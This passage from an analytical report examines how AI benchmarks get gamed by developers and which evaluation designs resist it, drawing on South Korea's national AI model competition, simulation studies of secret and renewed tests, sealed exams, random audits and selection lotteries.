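Buyers have good reason to run their own trials. *More than Marketing?* (2024), which draws on interviews with practitioners, concluded that most benchmarks provide limited information for deployment decisions, and that even ideal ones would not remove the need for human evaluation. Vendors' private benchmarks are even harder to use. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement gave no results for rival companies' models and did not explain how OpenAI had built or checked the test.

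### What a shortlist hides

A buyer who runs trials can still miss the best system if public rank decides which systems get a trial. Suppose six systems are on offer, with these (invented) results:

| Public rank | Public score | Buyer's own tasks done correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 64 |
| 2 | 81 | 66 |
| 3 | 79 | 61 |
| 4 | 78 | 73 |
| 5 | 76 | 60 |
| 6 | 74 | 68 |

A buyer who chooses the top-ranked system gets 64 tasks done. A buyer who tests the top three chooses the second-ranked system and gets 66 done. The fourth-ranked system would complete 73, but this buyer doesn't test it. Testing all six would find it but require three more trials.

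The wider list is worth paying for only if the buyer has enough tasks. If each trial costs $5,000, the wider list costs $15,000 more. If each extra task done correctly is worth $30, a company with 10,000 tasks a year would gain 700 successes, worth $21,000. A company with 1,000 tasks would gain only $2,100, so it would do better to stop at three trials.

The example also favours long shortlists more than most real cases would. Suppose systems' results on the buyer's work follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five tasks per hundred. Testing six systems instead of three would then gain about two tasks per hundred on average if public rank were unrelated to those results, and nothing if rank predicted them perfectly. Even with a gain of two per hundred, the company would need to run about 24,000 tasks to recover the $15,000 within a year. So a narrow shortlist may be a sensible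 way to save money, even for a buyer who knows that the ranking is imperfect.

Trials can also rank systems wrongly. In roughly one trial in seven with 100 independent tasks per system, a system with a true success rate of 73% would score lower than one with a true success rate of 66%.

A shortlist also changes which developers benefit from gaming. If the developer of the fifth system gamed its way into the top three, the system would use up one of the buyer's trials and then lose. If the developer of the fourth system added two points by gaming, the system would get a trial and win, and the buyer would be better off. Developers therefore gain most from gaming when their systems are just below the cut-off and would do well in a trial. If the buyer skips the trials, gaming benefits any developer who can use it to reach first place.

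Some evidence suggests that people do not realise how much better they would find a rival product until they try it. In an earlier a16z survey, software developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried a rival, Cursor.

### A competition that cut its top scorer

In June 2025, South Korea launched a project to build national AI models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and planned to eliminate teams in rounds until two remained. In each of the first two rounds, benchmarks were worth 40 points, expert assessments 35 and user evaluations 25.

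The prize for each team that survived the second round was six months of computing, which the ministry valued at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million), as Ahn Se-jun reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (2026).

In the first round, in January 2026, LG AI Research had the highest score in all three categories and a total of 90.2, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Some of the benchmarks were specific to each team's goals, and both LG AI Research and Upstage got full marks on theirs. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry agreed these individual tests with the entrants and says it checked that they did not favour anyone.

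Asia Business Daily reported that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. The ministry also removed Naver Cloud because its model processed video and sound using components whose weights another developer had trained, and the rules required teams to train their models from scratch. The ministry then held an extra selection to bring the number of teams back up, and the start-up Motif Technologies won.

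For the second round, the ministry gave 25 of the 40 benchmark points to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by a private company in San Francisco. The other 15 went to tests by a Korean state agency. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) gives the index scores. The totals come from *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026), an opinion column by Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University.

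| Developer | Score on the public index | Total, out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | Advanced |

Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the index, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China. But Motif came last of the four in every other part of the evaluation.

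### What decided the result

Motif objected that its 16-point lead over LG AI Research on the index had shrunk to about four points in the government's scoring. Rescaling alone accounts for this, because the index runs to 100 and counted for only 25 points. Lee Seung-hyun defended the smaller gap as a reasonable correction, saying that nobody knows quite what a gap of 16 points means.

The official weights are a poor guide to how much each category affected the ranking, because a category changes the order only as far as the competitors' scores differ on it. Experts could award 35 points, but their highest and lowest totals were only 2.4 points apart. The gap was four points on the benchmarks and five in the user evaluations. Without the user evaluations, LG AI Research would have been eliminated instead of Motif, although a vice minister said that no single category had been decisive. Motif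 had 51.7 points from benchmarks and experts together, and the published figures imply that LG AI Research had about 50.

A heavier weight on the public index would also have saved Motif. It would have overtaken LG AI Research if the index had counted for a little under 40% of the total, with everything else reduced in proportion, and come first if the index had counted for a little under half.

It is hard to say whether the government dropped the most capable developer or corrected a misleading score. The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, according to Seo Hyo-bin in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (2026). Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were using, since SK Telecom and LG are far better known. If they did know, part of the result may reflect reputation. On the other hand, the index tests models only in English, a serious omission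 for a Korean national model. The state agency's tests included Korean and put Motif last, but only 0.7 points out of 15 behind the leader.

The ministry replied that it had raised the weight of practical use after the first round, agreed the criteria with the entrants and published them. Lee Seung-hyun thought the direction was right but the tools were weak, because ten experts' written judgements controlled 35 points. He also warned that if the index alone had decided the result, every team would have worked only on its index score in the next round. He said that regulators elsewhere, such as the EU with its AI Act, require evaluation but avoid naming a benchmark because any test they named would become a target.

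### Did the competition encourage gaming?

Seo Hyo-bin's *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* (2026) cites people in the industry who said that AfterQuery, a US data company, had approached the entrants around July 2026 and suggested that its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks. Lee Seung-hyun writes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. Motif said it had done no special training to raise its score, and nobody has established any wrongdoing.

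At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis investigated and found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. The ministry therefore left the dispute out of the scoring. Critics in the industry told Seo Hyo-bin that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, so it cannot tell what the developer trained the model on. A search for memorised answers would also miss training on the test task.

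One of the surviving teams said that even a fairly small model could score higher if its developers focused on a particular benchmark, and it wanted benchmarks to count for less. The claim may be true, but all three surviving teams had scored well below Motif on the index.

The incentive to prepare for the index was uneven. Each extra index point added about a quarter of a point to a team's total. Motif would have needed about 13 more index points to catch LG AI Research, more than quick preparation was likely to add. But second and third place were only 0.9 points apart in total, equivalent to less than four index points. The next cut is from three teams to two, so if the result is similar and the weights stay the same, a little extra training could win a team a place.

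The ministry may well change the weights. The science minister questioned whether rules from a year and a half earlier still suited the field, and in September the government was considering whether to hold the final evaluation at all. By October, the three teams were in the third round, and two finalists were expected to be chosen in February 2027 (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government also plans a separate project to compete with the leading Chinese open models, while the existing one turns towards industrial and practical uses (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

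No study has measured whether buying or funding by rank changes what developers do. Surveys record how buyers describe their choices, not how much business a developer gains by moving from fourth place to third. The Korean competition comes closer because its rules and rewards are public, but its entrants also wanted a high place on the index for the publicity. So even proof that one of them had trained for the test would not show that the government's 25 points were the reason.

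## Does keeping tests secret or renewing them stop gaming?

Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on its exact questions, but they can still train for the kinds of question they expect. In theory, a private test encourages broader work only while developers can't tell what it covers, and each round of testing gives them more clues. Renewing the tasks helps in the long run if the new ones cover work that the old ones missed. Most of the evidence for this comes from mathematical models and simulations, not from real leaderboards.

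### Rewarding work that the evaluator can't test

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The developer may know others, perhaps from its own internal tests. Each task *f* has a weight μ(*f*), which is its share of what people need. The evaluator wants the AI system with the highest weighted average across all tasks, but the developer wants only the highest published score. Training always improves real skill in this model, so gaming means training for the tested tasks and neglecting the rest, rather than memorising answers.

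If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, performance on other tasks doesn't affect the score, so a developer gains nothing by working on them, even if it knows that people need them. Truong and colleagues prove that for any incomplete list, there could be an unlisted task so important that the best system for society is not the top scorer. This is a worst case, and a fixed test can still work well if the skills it rewards also help with the tasks it omits.

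The evaluator can instead keep the list secret and draw one task from it at random after the developer has submitted its system. Let π̃(*f*) be the probability that the developer assigns to task *f* being drawn. The developer's best choice is the system that maximises the sum of π̃(*f*) × (score on *f*) over all the tasks the developer knows. A task counts towards this sum if the developer thinks it might be drawn, even if the evaluator does not know of it.

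Suppose people need coding, mathematics and Swahili translation equally, but the evaluator tests only coding and mathematics. A developer that spends a share *x* of its effort on a task scores 100√*x* on it.

| Evaluation | Effort on coding | Effort on mathematics | Effort on Swahili | Average over the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | 50% | 50% | 0% | 47.1 |
| Secret test, if the developer expects the three tasks with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% | 44% | 44% | 11% | 55.6 |
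| Best for society | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57.7 |

The secret test recovers most of the loss even though the evaluator can't test Swahili, because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. If the developer guessed correctly that there was no Swahili test, it would go back to ignoring Swahili.

Truong and colleagues also limit how much society can lose under a secret draw:

loss ≤ 4*B* × TV(μ, π̃)

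*B* is the largest difference that any task can show between two systems. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π̃. If the developer's beliefs match society's needs exactly, the distance is zero and the developer builds the best system for society. In the example, the distance is about 0.13 and *B* is 100 points, so the formula allows a loss of up to 53 points, while the actual loss is about two. The formula guarantees little unless the developer's beliefs are very close to society's needs, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that those beliefs can't always be measured.

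### Noise and leakage

A score based on one random task is very noisy. If a system succeeds at half of all tasks, its score on *k* random tasks has a standard deviation of about 50/√*k* percentage points. Using more tasks makes the score less noisy but lets developers learn more about the test.

Truong and colleagues measure this leakage by assuming that the developer starts with beliefs that match society's needs, then learns from every task the evaluator uses. After *m* tasks, the developer bases a share *m*/(*m* + *N*) of its belief on what it has seen, where *N* is the number of tasks that exist. With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, this share is one sixth (200/1,200) after 10 rounds and one half (1,000/2,000) after 50.

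| Tasks revealed per round | Standard deviation of a score | Rounds until the share is one sixth | Rounds until it is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 40 | 200 |
| 20 | 11 points | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 points | 2 | 10 |

An evaluator who reveals five tasks per round instead of 20 keeps the secret four times as long, but the scores are twice as noisy. Giving every system the same tasks removes some of this noise from comparisons, because an unusually hard set lowers every system's score.

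The loss to society is at most 4*B* times the share in the table. No loss can exceed *B*, so this limit adds no information once the share passes a quarter, which happens in round 17 with 20 tasks per round. A tighter version of the proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which extends the guarantee to round 50. The loss may still be small after that, because a developer that learns all about the secret tasks will train for the right things if those tasks already reflect what people need.

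Real leaderboards leak in a similar way. Chatbot Arena, for example, sends developers questions that sometimes come up again.

### Why new tasks have to fill gaps

If an evaluator writes new mathematics questions every month, memorising the old ones is useless, but developers will still learn that the test is mostly mathematics. In Truong and colleagues' model, new questions solve this problem only if they also change what the test covers.

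In each round of that version, the evaluator discovers a kind of task that the test under-represents, and larger gaps are more likely to be found. The evaluator then gives tasks of that kind a share ρ of the test and shrinks everything else in proportion. If each correction matched society's needs perfectly, each round would multiply the mismatch by 1 − ρ. With ρ at 10%, 35% of the original mismatch would remain after 10 rounds and 12% after 20. Real corrections are narrower, so the theory allows some mismatch to persist.

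Changing the test also makes developers' old information less useful, so an evaluator who corrects gaps quickly can afford to reveal more tasks. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number per round:

*k** = σρ*N* / (√(ρ*N*) − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score on a single task, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 tasks, ρ at 10% and σ at 0.5, the formula recommends about five tasks. The score would then have a standard deviation of 22 points, far too much for ranking systems with similar scores. The formula adds the variance of the score to the limit on society's loss, as if a unit of each did the same harm, but an evaluator who needs a reliable ranking would give noise more weight. The formula was also a rough guide in the researchers' simulations. It recommended about 10 tasks in one setting and 12 in another, but the best numbers were 3 and 34. In the second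 setting, many other numbers did almost as well.

Evaluators can find gaps in a test by reading users' reports of failures, checking which languages and kinds of reasoning it leaves out, or seeing whether the ranking changes on different tasks. Adding the missing tasks may take longer than finding them. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year.

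### An experiment with MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested their theory on simulated developers, using real answers to MMLU-Pro, a successor to the MMLU benchmark. From 48 AI models' results on 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills and how much each question depended on each skill. They then assembled a pool of 400 questions. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills, so it could use only the 90 questions that didn't need the other four. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

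However many questions the evaluator published, the benefit to society stayed well below the best possible level, because none of them gave the developer a reason to work on the four missing skills. When the evaluator drew questions secretly, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice questions came close to the best result. Developers that knew about fewer skills did worse, and extra practice questions could not make up most of the difference.

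The researchers also ran the simulation for 200 rounds. Without correction, society's loss grew over time, and faster when the evaluator revealed more questions per round. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. The loss was worst when the evaluator revealed many questions and corrected gaps slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default. The average loss per round was still at most a few hundredths, on a scale where single-round results ranged from about 0.25 to 0.55, so leakage did much less damage than the theory allows.

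This experiment was a simulation, and no AI model was trained. The simulated developer has a fixed capacity, so any gain in one skill reduces others, but in practice training one skill may improve another. If it does, publishing a test would do less harm than the simulation suggests, and keeping the test secret would help less.

### A simulated market

Truong and colleagues' model has one evaluator and one developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole market over 40 monthly rounds, in which the actors can see only some of what happens. The two papers share three authors.

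| Actor | What it decides | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI developers | How to split a budget between research, safety and product, and which benchmarks to prioritise | Scores, news, rivals' announcements, and their own funding, market share and safety incidents |
| One evaluator | When to add benchmarks, on a mostly preset schedule | Published scores |
| One media outlet | What to report | Scores, incidents, announcements, funding and regulation |
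| One regulator | Whether to issue advice, order an audit or impose a penalty | Scores, market shares, incidents and news |
| Four types of funder | Which developers to back | Scores, market shares, incidents, news, regulation and one another's funding |
| 51 groups of customers | Which developer to use | Scores, news and their own experience |

Developers can't see their rivals' budgets. No one can see the systems' true abilities, exactly what each benchmark rewards, or how satisfied customers really are.

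In one mode of the simulation, a language model makes decisions for the developers, regulator and funders. Each month it reads a briefing for the actor it is playing and replies with a decision and its reasons. In the other mode, those actors follow fixed rules, such as moving money from research to safety after an incident. Customers and the media follow rules in both modes.

Each AI system has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (using tools to complete tasks in several steps). A benchmark's score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus noise, and a published score never goes down. Customers' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, but with different weights. Reasoning accounts for about 26% of the benchmarks' weight on average but only 18% of what customers need at the start, while communication accounts for 17% of the benchmarks'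 weight and 27% of what customers need. Developers that follow the benchmarks therefore neglect some of what customers want.

### Why private tests sometimes widened the gap

Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to what it tests. They compared five arrangements of 13 benchmarks: all public, all partly private, all fully private, a mixture, and a control. In the fully private arrangement, developers got results only every three months, and the hidden questions rewarded a somewhat different mix of abilities from the one described publicly. The control had the same delay, but its hidden questions rewarded the same mix as the public ones.

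Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the actors in ten runs of each arrangement. Making every benchmark private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap in all ten runs on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the rule-based mode, with 50 runs per arrangement, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four. The direction of change was the same in both modes for 12 of the 13. In the control, each gap widened in roughly half the runs, as expected by chance, so the delay alone does not explain the pattern.

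The explanation lies in how the hidden questions shift the weights. Suppose a developer's system has an ability of 70 in reasoning and 50 in knowledge:

| Benchmark | Public weights | Public score | Hidden weights | Private score | Customers' satisfaction | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% reasoning, 10% knowledge | 68 | 75% reasoning, 25% knowledge | 65 | 60 | From 8 to 5 |
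| Clinical | 25% reasoning, 75% knowledge | 55 | 40% reasoning, 60% knowledge | 58 | 54 | From 1 to 4 |

In both cases, the hidden questions spread the weight more evenly. The mathematics score falls because some weight moves away from the system's stronger ability, and the clinical score rises because some weight moves towards it. The system hasn't changed, so customers are as satisfied as before.

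The researchers' choices also affected which gaps widened. When they added a benchmark of specialist knowledge to the starting set, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. When they counted only the customers who cared most about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening.

Dave and colleagues then found that, in the rule-based runs, 93–96% of the change came from applying different weights to the same abilities. Private tests barely changed which abilities the developers built. The simulation therefore shows that a private test can give a misleading score if it rewards the wrong things, but it provides little evidence about whether secrecy discourages gaming. In *Strategic Evaluation*, by contrast, the whole benefit of secrecy comes from developers changing what they work on.

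### Can language models stand in for firms?

The plausible reasons a language model gives for a company's decisions are weak evidence that a real company would act the same way. When all the tests were private, for example, the simulated developers plausibly attributed their flat scores to the three-month delay and saw no need to panic.

One problem is that the developers' behaviour depends on which language model plays them. The delay or other features of private tests came up in about 32% of the two Claude models' monthly plans and 14% of GPT-5.5's. Safety incidents came up in 62% of Sonnet's plans, 33% of Opus 4.6's and 21% of GPT-5.5's. Developers played by Opus spent a smaller share of their budgets on safety. The main effect of private tests on the largest gaps appeared with all three models, but Opus and GPT-5.5 had only three runs per arrangement.

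The same language model can also respond differently to the same event. In one trial, an open-source developer suddenly released a system that nearly matched the leader's. Four of its five rivals then raised the share of their budgets spent on research by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three later runs of the same trial, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how companies would respond.

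Both the rule-based and language-model modes produced the main result, which shows that it doesn't depend on the language models' reasoning. But both modes use the same benchmarks, weights and scoring formula, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Their results could differ where behaviour had more influence. In a small side experiment that let developers pay for extra submissions, the market became more concentrated in the rule-based runs and less concentrated in the two language-model runs, though neither result was firmly established.

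The main experiment also left out many of the choices that matter for gaming, such as buying practice questions, training on leaked answers and selective submission. The researchers represented contamination and training on the test task together, through the difference between public and hidden weights. They did not compare the simulated decisions with those of real firms. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and do not use it to predict any real market.

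### More tests or less use of old ones

When most people look at the same few tests, each test is worth more to a developer that games it. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, simulated how attention concentrates on a few benchmarks. At each step, someone who wants to evaluate an AI model arrives. With probability γ, this person creates a new benchmark. Otherwise, they choose an existing one, and the chance of choosing benchmark *i* is proportional to

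*A*ᵢ^1.5 × exp(−β*O*ᵢ).

*A*ᵢ is the benchmark's popularity, which grows by one with each use. *O*ᵢ is its overuse, which also grows by one with each use but declines when people use other benchmarks. The parameter β sets how strongly people avoid overused benchmarks.

Cebrian and colleagues found that, over 10,000 steps, the rate of new benchmarks (γ) mattered much more than the penalty for overuse (β). With almost no new benchmarks, a single benchmark took nearly all the attention, however strong the penalty. Once the rate reached about one in 10,000, the concentration index fell below 0.2, almost regardless of the penalty. The index is the sum of the squared shares of attention, so it is 1 if one benchmark gets all the attention and 0.2 if five share it equally.

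These results are hard to reconcile with the formula. At a rate of one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 steps adds only one new benchmark on average, too few to turn a near-monopoly into the equivalent of five equal shares. Without a penalty, a benchmark with a popularity of 1,000 is about 32,000 times as likely to be chosen as a new one with a popularity of 1. New benchmarks would then hardly ever be used, so the penalty should matter a great deal. The reported threshold is therefore not a reliable guide for policy, though it is sensible to think that people need alternatives before they can leave an overused test.

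The model also tracks only attention, not gaming or capability. More tests could reduce the reward for gaming any one of them, but would also give developers more results to choose from when they advertise.

### Sealed exams and the case against secrecy

If a test stays secret permanently, outsiders can't check it. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, point out that closed benchmarks make it hard to tell why a score changed. They also cite researchers who corrected faulty questions in GSM8K. Two models had made the same number of errors on the original version, but on the corrected version one made eight times as many errors as the other. If the questions had been secret, only the test's owner could have found the faults. An outside auditor could inspect a private test in confidence, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

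Some benchmarks have a public set of questions for practice and a private set for the official score. Cruz and Aji object that developers can still train for the type of task being tested. Secrecy also doesn't prevent selective submission.

They propose an occasional exam with temporary secrecy, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. It would run as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the input format, time limits and scoring method, but not the tasks or even the types of task.
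2. Outside experts propose tasks, and a small committee selects and seals them. People who write tasks should not enter models in the same round.
3. The organisers publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed tasks, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody altered them.
4. Each developer commits to one fixed version of its system before seeing any tasks.
5. The organisers run every entry with the same software and settings.
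6. After announcing the results, they release the tasks, the scoring code and the software.

Committing to one version stops a developer from publishing the best of many attempts. Hiding the types of task makes it harder to train for the exam's format. A sealed exam is meant to give models no practice at all, whereas tune-before-test gives them all the same practice. The later release lets outsiders look for mistakes. If the organisers find a scoring error during the exam, they would correct it and rerun all the entries.

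In Truong and colleagues' model, releasing everything is the fastest possible leak. The next exam would therefore have to cover new kinds of work, since developers could otherwise prepare for it by training on the last one. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that good tasks are already scarce, and suggest public credit and awards for people who write them. With an annual exam, buyers would also have no score for any system released since the last one.

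Closed commercial models are harder to examine securely. The organisers can run an open model on their own computers, but to test a closed model they would have to send the questions to its developer's servers. The developer would promise not to change the version during the exam, but outsiders would have little way to check. The digital fingerprint doesn't help with this, and it can't show whether a committee member leaked a task beforehand.

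## Which other selection rules slow the spread of gaming?

Buyers, funders and leaderboard operators can also keep a test unchanged but change how they reward high scores. They can audit some developers at random, choose among good candidates by lottery, require developers to disclose how they got their scores, or reward several kinds of success at once. The evidence on audits and lotteries comes mainly from simulations of science, so it applies only partly to AI.

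### Random audits

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) adds audits to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which careless labs publish more and so multiply. At regular intervals, the program picks one lab at random from those with at least 50 papers and no previous audit. The auditors know the lab's true false-positive rate. If the rate is above 5% and among the worst third in the field, the program replaces the lab with a copy of a productive one. The audited lab, the lab it descended from and its own descendants also each raise their effort by five points out of 100.

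The table shows how many of 500 runs avoided a collapse to the highest possible false-positive rate, 67%.

| Steps between audits | Share of papers audited | Runs that avoided collapse | Estimated cost per published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0.2% | $0 |
| 150 | 0.59% | 18% | $52 |
| 75 | 1.35% | 71% | $118 |
| 50 | 1.94% | 95% | $169 |

Auditing research funded by the US National Institutes of Health at the highest rate would cost $15.9 million a year. That estimate may be ten times too high, because Barnett and colleagues assume one month of an auditor's time, worth about $8,750, for every ten papers, but their totals work out at one month for every paper.

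Removing labs contributed nothing to this success. With an audit every 75 steps, only 0.4% of runs avoided collapse when labs were removed but nobody took more care afterwards, compared with 90% when labs took more care and none were removed. At that rate, audits remove a lab about once in 225 steps, while the program replaces one at every step, so removals hardly affect which labs multiply.

The result therefore rests on the assumption that labs improve after an audit, and they must not improve too much. When effort rose by one point, every run avoided collapse. When it rose by ten, only 9% did. By the formulas of the original model, a lab that goes from an effort of 75 to 76 loses about 0.6% of its publications, but one that goes to 85 loses about 6%, and other labs then copy it less. The improvement also has to spread. If only the audited lab took more care, 5% of runs avoided collapse,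 compared with 43% if only its relatives did. (Barnett and colleagues' discussion credits the audited labs more, which doesn't match their own table.)

Audits never worked in a field that started with an effort of 50 or 10. Cutting corners increases publications more at these levels than at higher ones, since one point less effort brings 1.1% more publications at 50 and about 7% more at 10. If gaming is already common among AI developers, occasional audits may come too late to stop it.

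Real auditors can't see a lab's true false-positive rate, so Barnett and colleagues also simulated auditors who count only visible mistakes, which appear in a quarter of papers with a false finding. With an audit every 200 steps and small improvements afterwards, false positives fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. Just over half of these runs avoided collapse.

Auditors could examine every variant an AI developer tested, and the scores of those it discarded. They could also search the training data for test questions and for practice sets bought to prepare for a particular benchmark, and check that the released model is the one that earned the score. *RSI-Master* (2026), a paper on structuring experiments in automated model improvement, lists reporting abuses to look for, such as keeping only lucky runs, hiding failed ones and crediting a small model with a larger model's score. The evidence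 would be in request logs, evaluation scripts and records of which model answered.

With so few leading developers, auditors could visit all of them instead of choosing some at random. But they would need plenty of material on each. When Barnett and colleagues allowed audits of labs with only 25 papers, the share of successful runs fell from 71% to 40%, because some good labs looked bad by chance. A developer may release only a few models a year, so auditors would learn more from its internal training runs than from its releases. A fixed standard would also be safer than "the worst third", which becomes more lenient as the whole field gets worse.

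### Lotteries and quality bars

Several research funders, including the European Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation, already use lotteries to award some grants. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) explain in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that most of these funders reject proposals below a quality threshold and draw at random from the rest.

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens simulated how different funding rules change research methods over many generations. New labs still copy those that publish most, but each study now costs money. At every step, ten labs apply for a grant and one gets it. Each lab's false-positive rate starts at 5%, and in this version careful work is no slower than careless work.

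| Rule | Result on its own | Result with other reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the lab with the most publications | False findings multiply | Improves only if the other reforms go very far |
| Pure lottery | Slower decline, but no better in the end | About the same as funding by publications |
| Fund the most rigorous lab | Few false findings if grants are small | Works with large grants too |
| Lottery among labs below a maximum false-positive rate | Fewer false findings, especially if grants are small | Larger reduction, and copes better with large grants |
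| Publish negative results | Works only if they count almost as much as positive ones | Less is needed if peer review also improves |
| Better peer review | Works only if nearly perfect | Less is needed if journals also publish negative results |

A pure lottery fails because it favours no lab, so it can't counteract the copying of the labs that publish most. Large grants are a problem because a careless lab that wins one early can publish a great deal before it needs another.

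The model's formulas show why the two publishing reforms need each other. Let α be a lab's false-positive rate, *p* the chance that a journal publishes a negative result, and *r* the chance that reviewers block an erroneous one. A test of a false hypothesis then leads to a publication with probability

α(1 − *r*) + (1 − α)*p*.

A higher α raises this probability whenever *p* + *r* is less than 1. Either reform alone therefore removes the advantage of carelessness only if it is complete, but together they can remove it at 50% each. Just beyond that point, careful work has only a tiny advantage. In the simulations, labs' own methods stayed poor under most combinations of the reforms, even where reviewers kept many of the errors out of print.

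The restricted lottery can be fairly lenient. In many cases, excluding only labs with a false-positive rate of 30% or more reduced the share of false results by 60%, compared with a pure lottery or funding by publications. Other reforms probably account for much of that reduction. If selection pushed every lab to the limit it faces, and there were no other reforms, 77% of published results would be false under the 30% limit and 92% under a pure lottery. If journals also published 30% of negative results and reviewers blocked 30% of errors, those figures would fall to 42% and 89%.

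The limit in this model applies to rigour, which the funder is assumed to be able to observe, and not to the number of publications. An AI buyer who drew lots among all systems above a certain leaderboard score would be applying the limit to the metric that can be gamed. In the earlier one-round example, where capability and gaming vary equally, such a lottery lowers the average of both by the same proportion, compared with choosing the top scorers. To separate capability from gaming, the buyer needs a second measurement, and can get it by trying out every system above the limit. The table compares four ways to choose a tenth of the field, with averages in standard deviations above the field's mean.

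| Rule | Winners' capability | Winners' gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by score | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Random choice from the top half by score | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Best fifth of the top half, in a trial with errors as large as the spread of capability | 1.32 | 0.25 |
| Best fifth of the top half, in a perfect trial | 1.74 | 0.11 |

Even the poor trial gives slightly better systems than the leaderboard does, with a fifth of the gaming. But it requires five trials for every system chosen. The calculation assumes that gaming doesn't help in the trial, which would be wrong if the buyer's trial tasks resembled the public test.

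With a bar, extra points above it bring no benefit, so the leaders have no reason to compete for first place. But, as with a shortlist, developers just below the bar gain most from gaming. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) examined this kind of sharp cutoff in review data from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Under existing lottery designs, changing one review by one point could change a candidate's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

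They propose a lottery in which the chance rises steadily with the score:

chance of selection = *w* × score + *b*, but never below 0 or above 1.

The funder chooses the slope *w*, then sets *b* so that the chances add up to the number of places. Suppose four systems score 30, 40, 70 and 80 out of 100, and there are two places. With *w* at 0.02 and *b* at −0.6, their chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. One extra point adds at most two percentage points to a system's chance, so gaming the metric for one more point gains little. A gentler slope weakens the incentive further but selects weaker systems more often.

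Even when it works as intended, a lottery among candidates above a threshold can pass over someone who is clearly better than one of the winners, as Goldberg and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. They also proved that a funder who knows exactly how scores relate to quality can always do at least as well, on average, by choosing without randomness. But their proof treats the scores as fixed, so it doesn't count the benefit of competitors gaming less because a few extra points matter less. Nobody has measured how large that benefit would be for AI developers.

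### Audit trails and variant counts

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to have an audit trail. It would cover manual checks and precautions against leaks, list any requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions omit, and state how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are known to be cleaner than others, developers would report a second score on those alone. Ganhotra would apply the same rules to companies' internal benchmarks.

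A second score that counts only the sound tasks can reverse a ranking. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are faulty. Model A passes 60 of the sound tasks and 10 of the faulty ones, while model B passes 55 and 20. B leads by 75 to 70 overall, but A leads by 86% to 79% on the sound tasks. Readers would also need the verdict on each task, because auditors disagree about which tasks are faulty. In its review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI flagged 200 broken tasks with an automated pipeline and 249 with human reviewers.

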